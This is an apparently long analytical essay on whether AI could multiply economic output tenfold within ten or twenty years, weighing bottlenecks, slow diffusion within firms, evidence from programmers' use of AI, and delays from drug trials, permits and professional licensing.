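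Until output reaches that ceiling, growth depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with the model of automated research by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bottlenecks work the same way in both models, which differ on whether AI will take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

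One reason to expect faster growth is that companies have the most to gain from automating whatever is scarce. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti treat ideas as a single stock that improves machines at every task, so researchers in their model can't concentrate on the bottlenecks. In reality, a shortage of electricians would raise their wages, and so increase the profit from inventing a robot electrician. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and Coey suggests adding them because slow growth in human labour is the main limit on output in the model.

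These are reasonable criticisms, but Coey doesn't build the alternative model or estimate how much faster growth would be. High rewards also don't guarantee quick results. Companies have been working on self-driving cars for more than 20 years, and the potential market is very large.

The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts an end to human bottlenecks, with robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030 and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Unlike earlier machines, which each learned one job, AI can now apply what it learns on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the industry, would hardly show this change. The post's author thinks robots now mainly need more computing power, training data and ordinary hardware engineering.

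The point about the data is strong, because a trend that ends in 2023 can't rule out a break caused by later AI. The date is much less certain, because it assumes that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, which Moravec's paradox gives some reason to doubt. Bayesian Investor also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once machines replace human labour, but expects energy to become the next limit. The elasticity would then still matter, because it would determine how much a shortage of energy held back everything else.

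Shulman accepts that cheap computing ran into bottlenecks. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as the people who once worked as "computers", but the value of that arithmetic has grown far less. He argues that such bottlenecks explain the past but would not limit growth if AI could do every job. His comparison with a doubling population applies here too. A country with twice as many people has twice as many cooks, electricians, nurses and accountants, so no task falls behind. AI and robots that could do any job would likewise relieve all the bottlenecks at once.

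Shulman's argument requires machines that can do physical work as well as office work. If AI does only office work, the bottleneck formula still applies, as it would to a population that doubled its accountants and added no nurses. Economists can check his view against computing's share of national income, which has fallen since 2000. As AI takes over more kinds of work, he expects each doubling of computing to raise the computer industry's revenue by a full doubling or more, instead of the historical fifth. If he is right, computing's share of income should start to rise well before machines can do everything.

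## Why firms are slow to reorganise

A machine that can do a task doesn't raise output until firms start using it, and often not until they have rearranged other work around it. Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work and rules that make it useful. It took decades for electricity. If it takes as long for AI, living standards in 2046 could still be far below ten times today's, even if machines can do most jobs by 2030.

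The best-known version of this argument is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, as those of electricity, computers and the internet did. They say the argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

### The steps from a model to higher output

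Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path into four steps: invention, product development, adoption and adaptation. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example from programming. A language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is the product. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. During adaptation, people come to expect software made just for them.

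Turning an invention into a product takes time mainly because customers need it to be reliable. An AI that gets each step of a job right 98 percent of the time will finish a 20-step job without an error only about two times in three. Companies have to find many of these errors in real use, which is slow when errors do serious damage. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human within hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than 20 years because their developers had to test improvements on real roads.

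A developer's own tests can also mislead. *Lab vs. Life*, a review of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, repeats their example of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

An AI product also needs information about the firm that uses it. Employees often know how to do things that nobody has written down, and privacy rules may stop a hospital or bank from sharing its records with an AI company. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect AI to learn many jobs separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

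Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2026 interview that start-ups adopt products such as Claude Code, the company's coding tool, many months earlier than large companies do (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). A programmer can easily set it up, but in a large company lawyers have to approve it first, and security and compliance staff have to check it. Executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, explain it to managers two levels down, and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

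People may hardly use a tool even when they have access to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, less than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply once OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to these models automatically. This improvement to the product removed much of the delay almost immediately.

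The hours people spend using AI matter more than the number of users. According to *Lab vs. Life*, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that people produced about 25 percent more while using AI. Using it in every working hour with the same benefit would have produced a one-time gain of 25 percent. AI has improved greatly since then, but a tenfold rise requires a gain of 900 percent. Helping people do their present jobs a little faster won't produce that, even if everyone uses AI.

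Larger gains require firms to redesign jobs. If a bank's AI can assess loan applications, the bank still has to decide who is responsible for a bad loan, when a person should overrule the AI, and what the loan officers will do instead. The officers need retraining, and they have little reason to help build a system that may replace them. Their manager may lose staff and status if the system succeeds.

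Firms also have to change the right part of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan repeatedly find that AI speeds up steps that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier computers had already made them fast. Regulation or coordination often slows the remaining steps. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the consequences of not modernising it are obvious.

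### Factories and the electric motor

The electric motor is the standard example of slow reorganisation. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. You On AI's *The Electric Motor Transition* describes how factories first used electricity only to replace the steam engine. They kept the shaft, the belts and the layout, and most of the inefficiency remained.

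The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then remove the shaft, arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory, and run one machine without powering all the others. But this meant rebuilding the factory, so an owner whose steam-powered plant still worked had good reason to wait until it wore out.

The economic historian Paul David measured how long American factories took to switch to electric power, and Buteau summarises his findings in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share reached half about 40 years after the start of the electrical age. Productivity growth in manufacturing accelerated only then, by about five percentage points a year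 between 1919 and 1929. David linked this acceleration to factories installing motors on individual machines.

Electricity gave manufacturing a large boost once firms had reorganised, but it was far smaller than the boost in the high forecasts for AI. An extra five percentage points of growth a year for a decade leaves output about 60 percent higher than it would have been. A tenfold rise in living standards over 20 years requires about ten extra points a year, for twice as long and across the whole economy.

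AI should reach firms faster than electric motors did. Electrification had to wait for power stations and cables, while AI software reaches offices through existing computers and internet connections. This removes much of the delay in getting the technology, but firms still need time to redesign work around it. Robots are more like electric motors, because firms will have to install them in warehouses, kitchens and hospitals built for people.

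### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make the early gains hard to see, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Power Magazine describes it as a period in which investment comes years before any measurable gain.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. The firm now sells 10 percent less with the same number of staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten employees are developing a better way of working, which is valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. When they finish, they return to their old jobs and everyone produces 30 percent more than before. Measured productivity rises 44 percent, from $90,000 to $130,000 per worker, which overstates the true gain. On a graph, the dip and the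 steep rise look like the letter J.

Slow growth in the official figures is therefore compatible with large gains later. But it isn't evidence that those gains are coming, because the figures would look much the same if AI weren't very useful yet.

The J-curve could hide the start of a boom for a year or two, but not for most of a decade. Suppose true growth had reached 12.2 percent a year, the rate needed for a tenfold rise in 20 years, while measured growth stayed at 2 percent. After one year, uncounted investment would have to make up 9 percent of the economy's output. After five years it would have to make up 38 percent, a larger share than almost any country invests in total.

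### How long other technologies took

Electricity is a single case, and AI's supporters could fairly call it an unusually slow one. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied a much wider range of technologies over two centuries. For each technology and country, they estimated the adoption lag, which is the time between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country, and how intensively people then used it. An extract in *technologies and their diffusion* (2018) gives an average lag of 42 years. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* gives an average of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries.

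These averages are poor predictions for AI in the United States because they include many poor countries and many technologies from a time when news and machines travelled by ship. The slowest adoptions took about ten times as long as the fastest, and lags have shrunk over time. By this measure, AI's lag is already close to zero in most countries, since anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot soon after its release.

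Differences in how intensively countries use technologies have been more persistent. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's data, developing countries use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, although the gap shows signs of closing for recent inventions. A country can therefore have a technology for a long time without getting its full benefit. This is the more relevant warning for AI, because access is nearly universal but people spent few hours using it, at least in 2024.

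Some evidence also suggests that economies have become better at absorbing new technology. An article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2025) finds that computing raised productivity faster and by more than steam power did in its early years. But computing didn't lift American growth above its usual range for long.

### What happened when programmers got AI

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost any other profession, and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier.

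The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and delivering software. Developers who used every generation of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 2.8 times as many commits, or batches of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that people can install.

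Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do after AI writes the code, such as reviewing it and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work. At that value, the bottleneck formula implies that making half of all tasks free would raise output by only about 26 percent if no workers moved to the other half.

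Users were a further limit. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces the study covered, but total use of new apps did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users take time to find good ones. The study couldn't measure software that companies write for themselves, so it may miss some of the most valuable uses.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company of that kind. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues approve and add to the company's code. The company gave its developers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound on what typical firms achieve.

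The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The changes also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute only part of the rise to developers' own use of AI, a 46 percent gain in their main estimate.

The order itself had little direct effect. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest users gained nothing. This may be because very productive developers use AI more. The gain was 44 percent in code created since 2022 but 12 percent in older code, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Banks, airlines and governments run on much older systems than this company does, so their gains may be smaller and slower.

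Reviewing then became the bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the company moved much of this work to AI. Automated reviews covered 84 percent of pull requests, up from 19 percent, while people reviewed 68 percent, down from 89 percent. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21 percent, down from about 39 percent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes as before without commenting. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there is no clear sign that quality fell, though reversals are a crude measure of it.

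This is good evidence that reorganisation does not always take decades, since the company changed an important part of its work within months. But the company sells software, its staff were used to new tools, and nobody had to rebuild a factory or change a law. Other developers have found the same problem harder to solve. In a survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up.

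Earlier data show a smaller effect. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29 percent of new functions in the United States in the programming language Python, but raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6 percent. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to how much more gets done. There is less evidence outside software. McElheran (2025) notes that firms have adopted AI more slowly than expected and there is little broad evidence of its effect on productivity.

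### The case for faster adoption

Amodei agrees that AI will take time to spread through the economy, but expects it to spread "much faster than any previous technology". In the interview with Patel, he described two fast exponentials, one in what AI can do and a second, following behind it, in how much the economy uses it.

His main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Fortune reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell to 47 percent, from 144 percent in the second quarter.

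This shows that businesses are buying AI very quickly, and few would spend such sums for long on something useless. But revenue measures what customers spend, not how much more they produce. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

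Extra work done with AI can also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, AI companies earn more but the court settles no more cases. Kapoor and Narayanan see this kind of arms race in both law and scientific research. In such cases AI companies' revenue overstates the benefit of AI, but it can also understate it, since a customer may gain far more from AI than it pays.

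The sums are still small compared with the world economy. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion at an annual rate, less than 0.1 percent of world output. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would reach an annual rate of $1 trillion after seven more quarters, or about 1 percent of world output. So the second exponential could continue for several years before it had much effect on GDP.

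Patel argues instead that people use "diffusion" as an excuse for what AI can't yet do. An AI worker should be easier to bring into a company than a person, because it can read all the company's messages and files in minutes, and the company can hire copies of one that has already done well. Firms hire people all the time despite the trouble and risk, so Patel reasons that they would hire AI just as readily if it could do the same work.

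Patel's own experience supports this. He has spent years trying to build AI tools for simple tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, and still hires people to do them. AI might do a 7-out-of-10 job, but he can't help it improve over months as he would an employee. An AI that learned on the job could adapt to a company's existing work, so the company would have less to reorganise. *Lab vs. Life* also suggests this possibility.

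If Patel is right, adoption could speed up suddenly once AI gains the missing abilities. If the main obstacle is how firms work, better models will help less. Studies of programmers give mixed evidence. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects with each generation of tools, and the effects tracked major model launches, which supports Patel's view. A study by He and colleagues found that the gains grew with a developer's experience of using AI, and that AI users didn't pull further ahead of colleagues who worked without it after a new model came out. This last result is weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the final release.

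Patel's comparison also leaves out some of what makes people easy to hire. Companies already have contracts, passwords, insurance and chains of command designed for human employees. A manager knows roughly what mistakes a new accountant might make and who would be responsible for them. An AI that could do everything an accountant does would still need new arrangements of this kind, although other firms could copy them once one firm had worked them out.

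### New firms instead of reformed ones

Established companies don't have to reorganise if new ones replace them. A start-up can design its work around AI from the beginning, just as the owner of a new factory could design the factory around electric motors. Gains were larger in newer code at the company He and colleagues studied, which suggests that a fresh start helps. *Lab vs. Life* mentions Uber, which grew quickly by disregarding taxi laws that its competitors obeyed.

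In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) gave the example of an advertisement from the Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, for one person who would use AI agents to do the work of a whole think tank. Cowen thinks this is probably possible already.

New firms can grow much faster than old ones change, but they start small. If AI-based start-ups had 1 percent of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would need almost six years to reach half. Such growth is plausible in software or research, where a firm can serve more customers without building much. It is harder in industries such as electricity, hospitals and housing, where a new company needs land, equipment and permits before it can serve anyone. Old firms can also survive for years on long contracts and customers who dislike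 switching, even when a rival is cheaper.

### How much delay the forecasts allow

Despite the think-tank example, Cowen expects the overall change to be slow. He says people will have to rebuild almost every institution, from companies and universities to charities and political parties, and "the human bottlenecks are slow". He notes that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He doesn't think AI will take that long, but he is convinced that people at Anthropic who expect the change within two years are wrong.

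Cowen gives no calculation, and a range of two to 40 years is consistent with both the high forecasts and ordinary growth. The table shows why the length of the delay matters so much. It gives the growth rate needed to reach a tenfold rise on time once firms have reorganised, assuming that output per head grows by 2 percent a year until then.

| Years before growth speeds up | Yearly growth then needed for 10x in 10 years | Yearly growth then needed for 10x in 20 years |
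|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 55.4% | 15.8% |
| 10 | impossible | 23.4% |
| 15 | impossible | 49.3% |

A five-year delay hardly affects the 20-year estimate, but for the ten-year forecast to come true, the economy would afterwards have to more than double every two years. In practice, growth would speed up gradually as some industries reorganised before others, which would narrow the gap between the two forecasts but not close it.

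Amodei himself allows for such a delay. He guesses that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center" is one to three years away, and that one or two years later AI companies' revenue will reach trillions of dollars. He says the revenue could take as long as five years to arrive, though he doubts it. Even $3 trillion of revenue would be only about 3 percent of world output, and most of a tenfold rise in living standards would still have to come from what customers did with the AI they bought.

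## Laws, permits, public bodies and politics

Some delays are outside a firm's control. A hospital that redesigns its work around AI must still wait for a regulator to approve a new drug, the city to allow a new wing, and the state to license its doctors. AI can finish some of the required steps in minutes, but others take just as long no matter how capable the applicant is.

### A new drug

A drug developer looks for a molecule that acts on a disease, tests it in cells and animals, and then runs trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in a larger group. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then reviews the results.

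| Step | Typical time | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4–5 years | Choosing a target, designing molecules | Laboratory and animal tests |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Applications, trial design | Watching for side effects |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Finding suitable patients | Treating and following them |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | Analysing data, writing reports | Following more patients, often for longer |
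| Approval | 1.3 years | Preparing and checking documents | Resolving doubts about safety and benefit |

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the times for trials and approval for 2011 to 2020, and *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives the time for discovery. Together they add up to about 15 years, the upper end of the 12-to-15-year range in a 2026 OpenAI policy paper.

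AI has already shortened discovery in at least one case. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to go from choosing a target to a finished molecule for a lung disease in about 18 months. Saving three years this way would cut the total from 15 years to 12. If AI made both discovery and approval instant, the trials would still take 9.2 years, so a molecule chosen today would reach patients in early 2036.

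AI also speeds up the paperwork, though this matters less. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that the drug company Merck cut the time to write a first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80. Nobody has independently replicated that figure. A finished and approved report takes 83 days on average, so even writing it instantly would save less than three months.

Researchers disagree about how far AI can shorten the trials themselves. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and researchers need many patients to distinguish a small benefit from chance. The number falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and he thinks a drug could take about a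 year from start to finish.

But Covid was spreading so fast that researchers could compare infections in the two groups within months. Teslo disputes Amodei's one-year figure in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, excerpted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2026). In chronic diseases, she argues, the outcomes that matter most, such as disability, can take years or decades to appear. A stronger drug lets researchers recruit fewer patients, but they still have to wait to see who becomes disabled. A blood test that predicted disability would shorten the wait, but researchers would first need long-term data to show that the test was reliable.

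Results so far suggest that AI is better at designing molecules than at predicting whether they will help patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that molecules discovered with AI passed phase 1 about 80 to 90 percent of the time, well above the historical average. In phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. The sample was small. As of July 2026, no drug discovered by AI had won FDA approval, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026). This is weak evidence against AI, because most of these drugs entered trials only a few years ago.

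If AI got better at choosing drugs that work, patients would benefit even if trials got no faster. OpenAI reports that 7.9 percent of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach approval. Doubling that share would produce twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials. Most of the extra drugs would still arrive too late to raise living standards much within ten years.

### Buildings and power lines

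San Francisco is an extreme example of slow permitting. A 2023 review by California's housing department found that developers there waited an average of 523 days for planning approval and another 605 days for building permits, about three years in all. A large block of flats then takes a year and a half or more to build.

AI can draw building plans, check them against the building code and answer a planner's questions the same day, but it can't shorten the legal period for neighbours to comment or hold a public hearing before the scheduled date. If the neighbours sue, the case will proceed on the court's timetable. AI might even lengthen the approval process by making objections easier to write.

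Power lines cross more land and need permission from more bodies. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for a federal permit in 2008. The government approved a route in 2015, but the developers had to change it, partly because the military objected, and they got final approval in 2023. They expected construction to take about three years. Robots that built the line in one year would have saved two years out of 18, whereas halving the time for permits would have saved more than seven.

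In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit for most federal environmental impact statements, which had taken an average of four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. AI could help agencies meet that limit by drafting the statements, but a survey of birds that migrate in spring and autumn still takes most of a year.

### Doctors and lawyers

An American doctor usually spends four years at university, four at medical school and at least three in supervised hospital training. A lawyer needs about seven years of university and usually has to pass the bar exam. AI doesn't need this education and can pass that exam, but it lacks permission to practise. Generally, only a licensed lawyer may represent someone else in an American court.

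For now, therefore, most AI in these professions works under a licensed person, and the rules on supervision limit how much it can raise output. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes on each patient and AI takes over everything except a two-minute check that the law requires. The doctor can then treat at most ten times as many patients, or four times as many if the check takes five minutes.

Removing the check raises the question of who is liable for mistakes. When a doctor makes a serious mistake, the patient can sue and a medical board can withdraw the doctor's licence. An AI company could buy insurance and accept the same responsibility, but insurers need data on errors to set a price, and courts decide who is to blame one case at a time.

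Medical licensing has changed slowly in the past. The University of Colorado began training nurse practitioners, nurses who can diagnose and prescribe, in 1965. Six decades later, only a little over half of American states let them practise fully without a doctor's supervision. Licensing may change faster for AI. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. However, renewals are among the simplest decisions a doctor makes, and the pilot covers only one state.

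### How much of the economy this covers

Sectors that governments run or closely regulate made up about a third of American GDP in the mid-2020s, based on industry shares published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

| Sector | Approximate share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Government, including state schools and public hospitals | 11% |
| Housing, including the value of living in a home one owns | 10% |
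| Private health care and social assistance | 8% |
| Construction | 4% |
| Private education | 1% |
| Total | 34% |

Adding banking, insurance, transport, electricity and law would bring the share close to half. The narrower total is a better starting point because a bank can automate much of its work under existing rules.

Suppose this third of the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year, machines produce unlimited amounts of everything else, and the elasticity of substitution between the two parts is 0.5. Under the bottleneck formula, total output then grows by a factor of a ÷ s, where a is the growth multiple of the regulated part and s is its original share. After 20 years, total output would be 1.49 ÷ 0.333, or about 4.5, times its original level.

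| Growth in the regulated third | Output after 20 years, elasticity 0.5 | Output after 20 years, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 4.5x | 2.4x |
| 4% a year | 6.6x | 3.5x |
| 6% a year | 9.6x | 5.1x |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the regulated third of the economy would have to grow by at least 6.2 percent a year for living standards to rise tenfold in 20 years, even if output in the rest of the economy were unlimited. A tenfold rise in ten years would require growth of at least 12.8 percent a year.

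The calculation is pessimistic because it treats the whole third as slow. No licensing law stops a hospital from automating its billing, and workers who lose jobs elsewhere could move into care or construction. Housing may be the hardest part to speed up. Americans complete about 1.5 million homes a year, or about 1 percent of the existing stock, so building five times as fast would add only about 5 percent a year.

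### Amodei's limits and poorer countries

Amodei accepts that intelligence alone can't produce instant change. He names five things that would limit even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter":

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and machines run at their own pace;
- missing data, as in particle physics;
- complexity that makes some systems unpredictable;
- constraints from people, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments;
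- the laws of physics.

Dario Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for instance by improving the clinical trial system or helping to create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. In biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of his essay but expects human imperfections and existing laws to slow progress more than he does. Neither piece calculates how much these limits slow growth.

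Amodei is less confident about economic growth in poorer countries than about new technology, because corruption and weak institutions hinder growth. His "dream scenario" is for these countries to grow 20 percent a year, about twice what China managed in its best two decades. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI, and half from the spread of new technologies. He stresses that this won't happen by default.

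He says 20 percent annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in 5 to 10 years, but it would probably take about 12. He puts the region's GDP per head at about $2,000, compared with roughly $13,000 in China. The region's population is growing by about 2.5 percent a year, so 20 percent growth in total GDP means only about 17 percent per person. He also expects much of the rest of the developing world to pass the current American level of about $75,000, but at that rate India would reach only about $15,000 after ten years.

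Health could improve sooner than income. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. A single-dose malaria vaccine would need far less administration than treating each infection, and mobile phones spread through Africa without charity. He also worries that some people will refuse the new technology, though he notes that most people eventually adopt useful products.

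In the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity*, the economic historian Carl-Benedikt Frey argues that machine translation and AI's help with office work will let more of the poorer countries export services, much as car manufacturing moved from Detroit to cheaper places. He doesn't expect these countries to catch up automatically. Licensing could also hold this trade back, since an accountant in Kenya may do an American company's books but generally can't sign its audit. The opportunity may also be brief if AI can soon do such work on its own.

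### Whether regulation could prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the stronger objections to explosive growth. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, which need so much computing power that they are hard to hide, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from AI companies. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, concludes that intense regulation could prevent a massive acceleration.

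But they think this is unlikely, because the potential gains would give governments and companies a powerful reason to relax or evade the rules, and because AI becomes cheaper to train as chips and software improve. They expect control of AI to look more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They cite England, which banned exports of key machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and people from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s.

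They accept that rules may cause delay, but delay matters much more to a 10- or 20-year forecast than to their forecast for the whole century. England's ban lasted about 60 years. Even a rule that lasted only 15 years could easily prevent a tenfold rise by 2046, though it would hardly affect their conclusion.

Samuel Hammond, an economist, argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that existing institutions can't support growth of 30 percent a year. He says growth that fast would require governments to violate property rights on a massive scale and change how they rule. Doubling the number of factories and power lines every two or three years, for example, would leave no time for the permits that SunZia needed.

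Hammond also rejects China's catch-up growth as a precedent. He notes that a person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. The comparison doesn't show where the limit is. Growth of 12 percent a year is much closer to China's pace than to 30 percent, and Hammond himself expects AI to cause a temporary speed-up that "could be quite dramatic".

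Frey's history suggests that institutions adapt, but over decades. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, the benefits of factories took decades to reach most people. In the late 19th-century United States, voters turned against monopolies and corruption, and Congress passed antitrust laws and created a merit-based civil service. Frey says this correction also took several decades. He hopes democracies will adapt faster to AI, but gives no reason to expect it within ten years.

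### Rivals, lighter rules and emergencies

Rules can change faster when delay helps a rival. The US health department's plan *Operation Trialblazer* (2026) opens with the threat from China, whose share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021. Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trialblazer to strengthen clinical trials* reports that a phase 1 trial takes an average of seven months in China and 17 or more in the United States. In Australia, a trial can begin within 70 days of a final plan. American developers take an average of 380 days from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to applying for a trial, and ethics reviews and contracts can then add up to 13 months.

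The United States responded fairly quickly in 2026. In June, the FDA explained which data companies could leave out of early applications and said this could save them 6 to 12 months (*Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026). It also proposed a pilot in which research institutions would help prepare applications, and launched it on 15 September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). A separate programme, begun in 2025, is meant to cut the final review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two (BioSpace, *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*).

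If all this works, a selected drug might reach patients in about 13 years instead of about 15. That would help patients, but it is far too small a change to make drug development several times faster. Trials take up most of the remaining time. OpenAI notes that the FDA had already cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, while average trial times rose from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 in 2014–2018.

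Companies also cause some of the delay. The health department cites a finding that 45 percent of changes to trial plans were at least partly avoidable. *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes a medical executive who warns that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success". Political change can slow reform too. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that by July, turnover among the FDA's leaders had made it uncertain how quickly the agency would carry out its AI strategy.

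A place with lighter rules can adopt a technology first and show others that it works. American companies already use data from early drug trials in Australia. But a drug tested there still needs FDA approval before Americans can buy it, and a hospital built by robots in Dubai doesn't shorten waiting times in Ohio. Such places speed up growth elsewhere only once larger countries accept their results or copy their rules.

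Governments can act much faster in an emergency. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany passed a law to get terminals for imported liquefied gas built faster, and the first one opened that December. Governments also sped up Covid vaccines. But in both cases they gave a few projects priority over everything else, and they bought vaccine doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked. A country can't give priority to every factory, clinic and power line, so faster growth throughout the economy would require permanent changes to the rules.

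### What delay can buy

Some of these delays prevent harm. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies elsewhere, but it affected very few American families. Trials also protect patients from drugs that don't work. So few drugs get through their trials that most would turn out to be failures if companies sold them straight after discovery.

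Hearings and environmental reviews exist partly because fast construction was once done without them. Building the American interstate highways forced about a million people from their homes, many of them in poor and Black neighbourhoods. GDP included the value of the roads but not what those people lost. Someone who values consent could reasonably accept slower growth to avoid repeating such displacement, although hearings also let homeowners block housing that other people need.

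A delay of a year or two for safety reduces the gains forecast over 20 years by relatively little, and a serious accident could reduce them much more. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and still has none in operation.

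## How economists build their estimates

Most of the low-growth forecasts come from multiplying three estimates: how much of the economy's work AI could affect, how much of that work firms will hand over to it within ten years, and how much they save on each task. All the delays from reorganisation, permits and licences go into the second estimate.

### Acemoglu's 0.7 percent

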